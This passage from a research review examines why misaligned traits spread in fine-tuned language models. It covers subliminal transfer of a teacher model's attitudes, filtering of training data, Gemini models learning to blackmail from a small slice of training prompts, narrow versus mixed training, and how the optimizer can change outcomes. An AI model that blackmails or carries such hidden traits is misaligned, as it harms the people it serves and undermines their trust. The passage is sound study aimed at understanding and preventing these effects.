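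A fourth explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data. Its original form requires both models to share starting weights, and the two Gemini models do not. However, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes related work in which a teacher's attitudes passed to models from other families, so different starting weights may not rule this explanation out. The attitudes passed on even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset, so the transfer cannot have depended on the exact wording.

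Three explanations remain. Mild instances of the trait may escape the filter and generalise to stronger ones. The model may infer what kind of assistant would have written the remaining responses and adopt that assistant's other traits. Or some examples may identify the model as Gemini, which brings back what it learned about Gemini in pretraining. Google DeepMind considers a simple version of this last explanation unlikely, because a single "Gemini" character should have made all three traits respond in the same way.

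Either of the first two would explain why small amounts of data had a large effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts, mostly about safety and refusals, increased it. But the measurements were noisy, and the researchers guessed which groups of prompts to test, so they have not identified which feature of the responses transmits the trait.

### Narrow experiments and mixed training

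Most experiments on emergent misalignment train on a single narrow dataset, whereas developers mix many kinds of data. *Narrow finetuning is different* argues that this limits what such experiments can show about deployed models. Narrow training leaves most behaviour out of the loss, and it may also make its subject too prominent in the model's internal activity. In an experiment by one of the essay's writers, models trained on documents containing a false fact brought it up in conversations where it was barely relevant. New models trained on a mixture of those documents and general text still believed the fact but seemed less preoccupied with it. The essay also suggests that narrowly learned behaviour may be more fragile when the context changes. Experiments with narrow training could therefore overstate how far a behaviour spreads in some cases and understate it in others.

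The essay mentions the optimizer's state as a further difference but does not explain how it might matter. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose examples of a behaviour always give one weight a gradient of 0.1, and batches of other data give it gradients of +1 or −1 that cancel on average. In narrow training, the typical size is 0.1, so each batch moves the weight by about one learning rate. If the behaviour appears in only 5% of batches, the typical size is close to 1, and each of those batches contributes about a tenth of a learning rate. With SGD, the contribution is a tenth in both cases. Under Adam, mixing in other data can therefore change the effect of the same examples, even when the other data neither oppose nor support the behaviour.

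One reply to the essay points out that all training after pretraining is narrow to some degree. Another answers that researchers' datasets are much narrower than developers', so the difference remains. The developers' experiments are relevant because some of them mixed narrow data with other training data. In OpenAI's health-only run, 95% of the data were the same as the baseline's, and the behaviour still spread well beyond health. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 5.4% of the prompts determined whether the model would blackmail. A small part of the data can therefore have broad effects even when it is mixed with other data.

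These results do not show that emergent misalignment would arise as often as it does in narrow experiments. A training mixture with many examples of good behaviour might suppress it, or might confine it to certain contexts, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. The objection also applies to parts of *Teaching Claude Why*, since the advice experiments fine-tuned an existing Claude model on one dataset at a time. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own narrow data, and the narrow experiments are directly relevant to those models.

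### What the developers' reports leave out

None of these comparisons varies the optimizer. Google DeepMind's two posts and OpenAI's account of the goblins do not name the optimizer used. Neither does the main text of the paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues, nor the methods and results sections of the paper by Kutasov and colleagues. Presumably each company used the same optimizer for all the models in a comparison. If so, the differences come from the data or the rewards, which matter a great deal under whatever optimizer the company chose. The comparisons can't be used to estimate how much another optimizer would change the results.

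The missing details also make it hard to combine the companies' findings. If Anthropic's advice data generalised well under one optimizer and another company's similar data generalised poorly under a different one, an outside researcher could not tell whether the data, the model or the optimizer was responsible for the difference. Undisclosed learning rates cause the same difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations may find that undocumented implementation details matter.

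Outsiders also cannot repeat the main experiments, because the companies keep the pretrained models and training mixtures private. Google DeepMind's filtering study comes closest to being repeatable, because Olmo's prompts and original responses are public. A researcher could fine-tune an open model on this data with AdamW and with Muon, replace the same small groups of responses, and check whether the traits appear and disappear in the same way with both optimizers.
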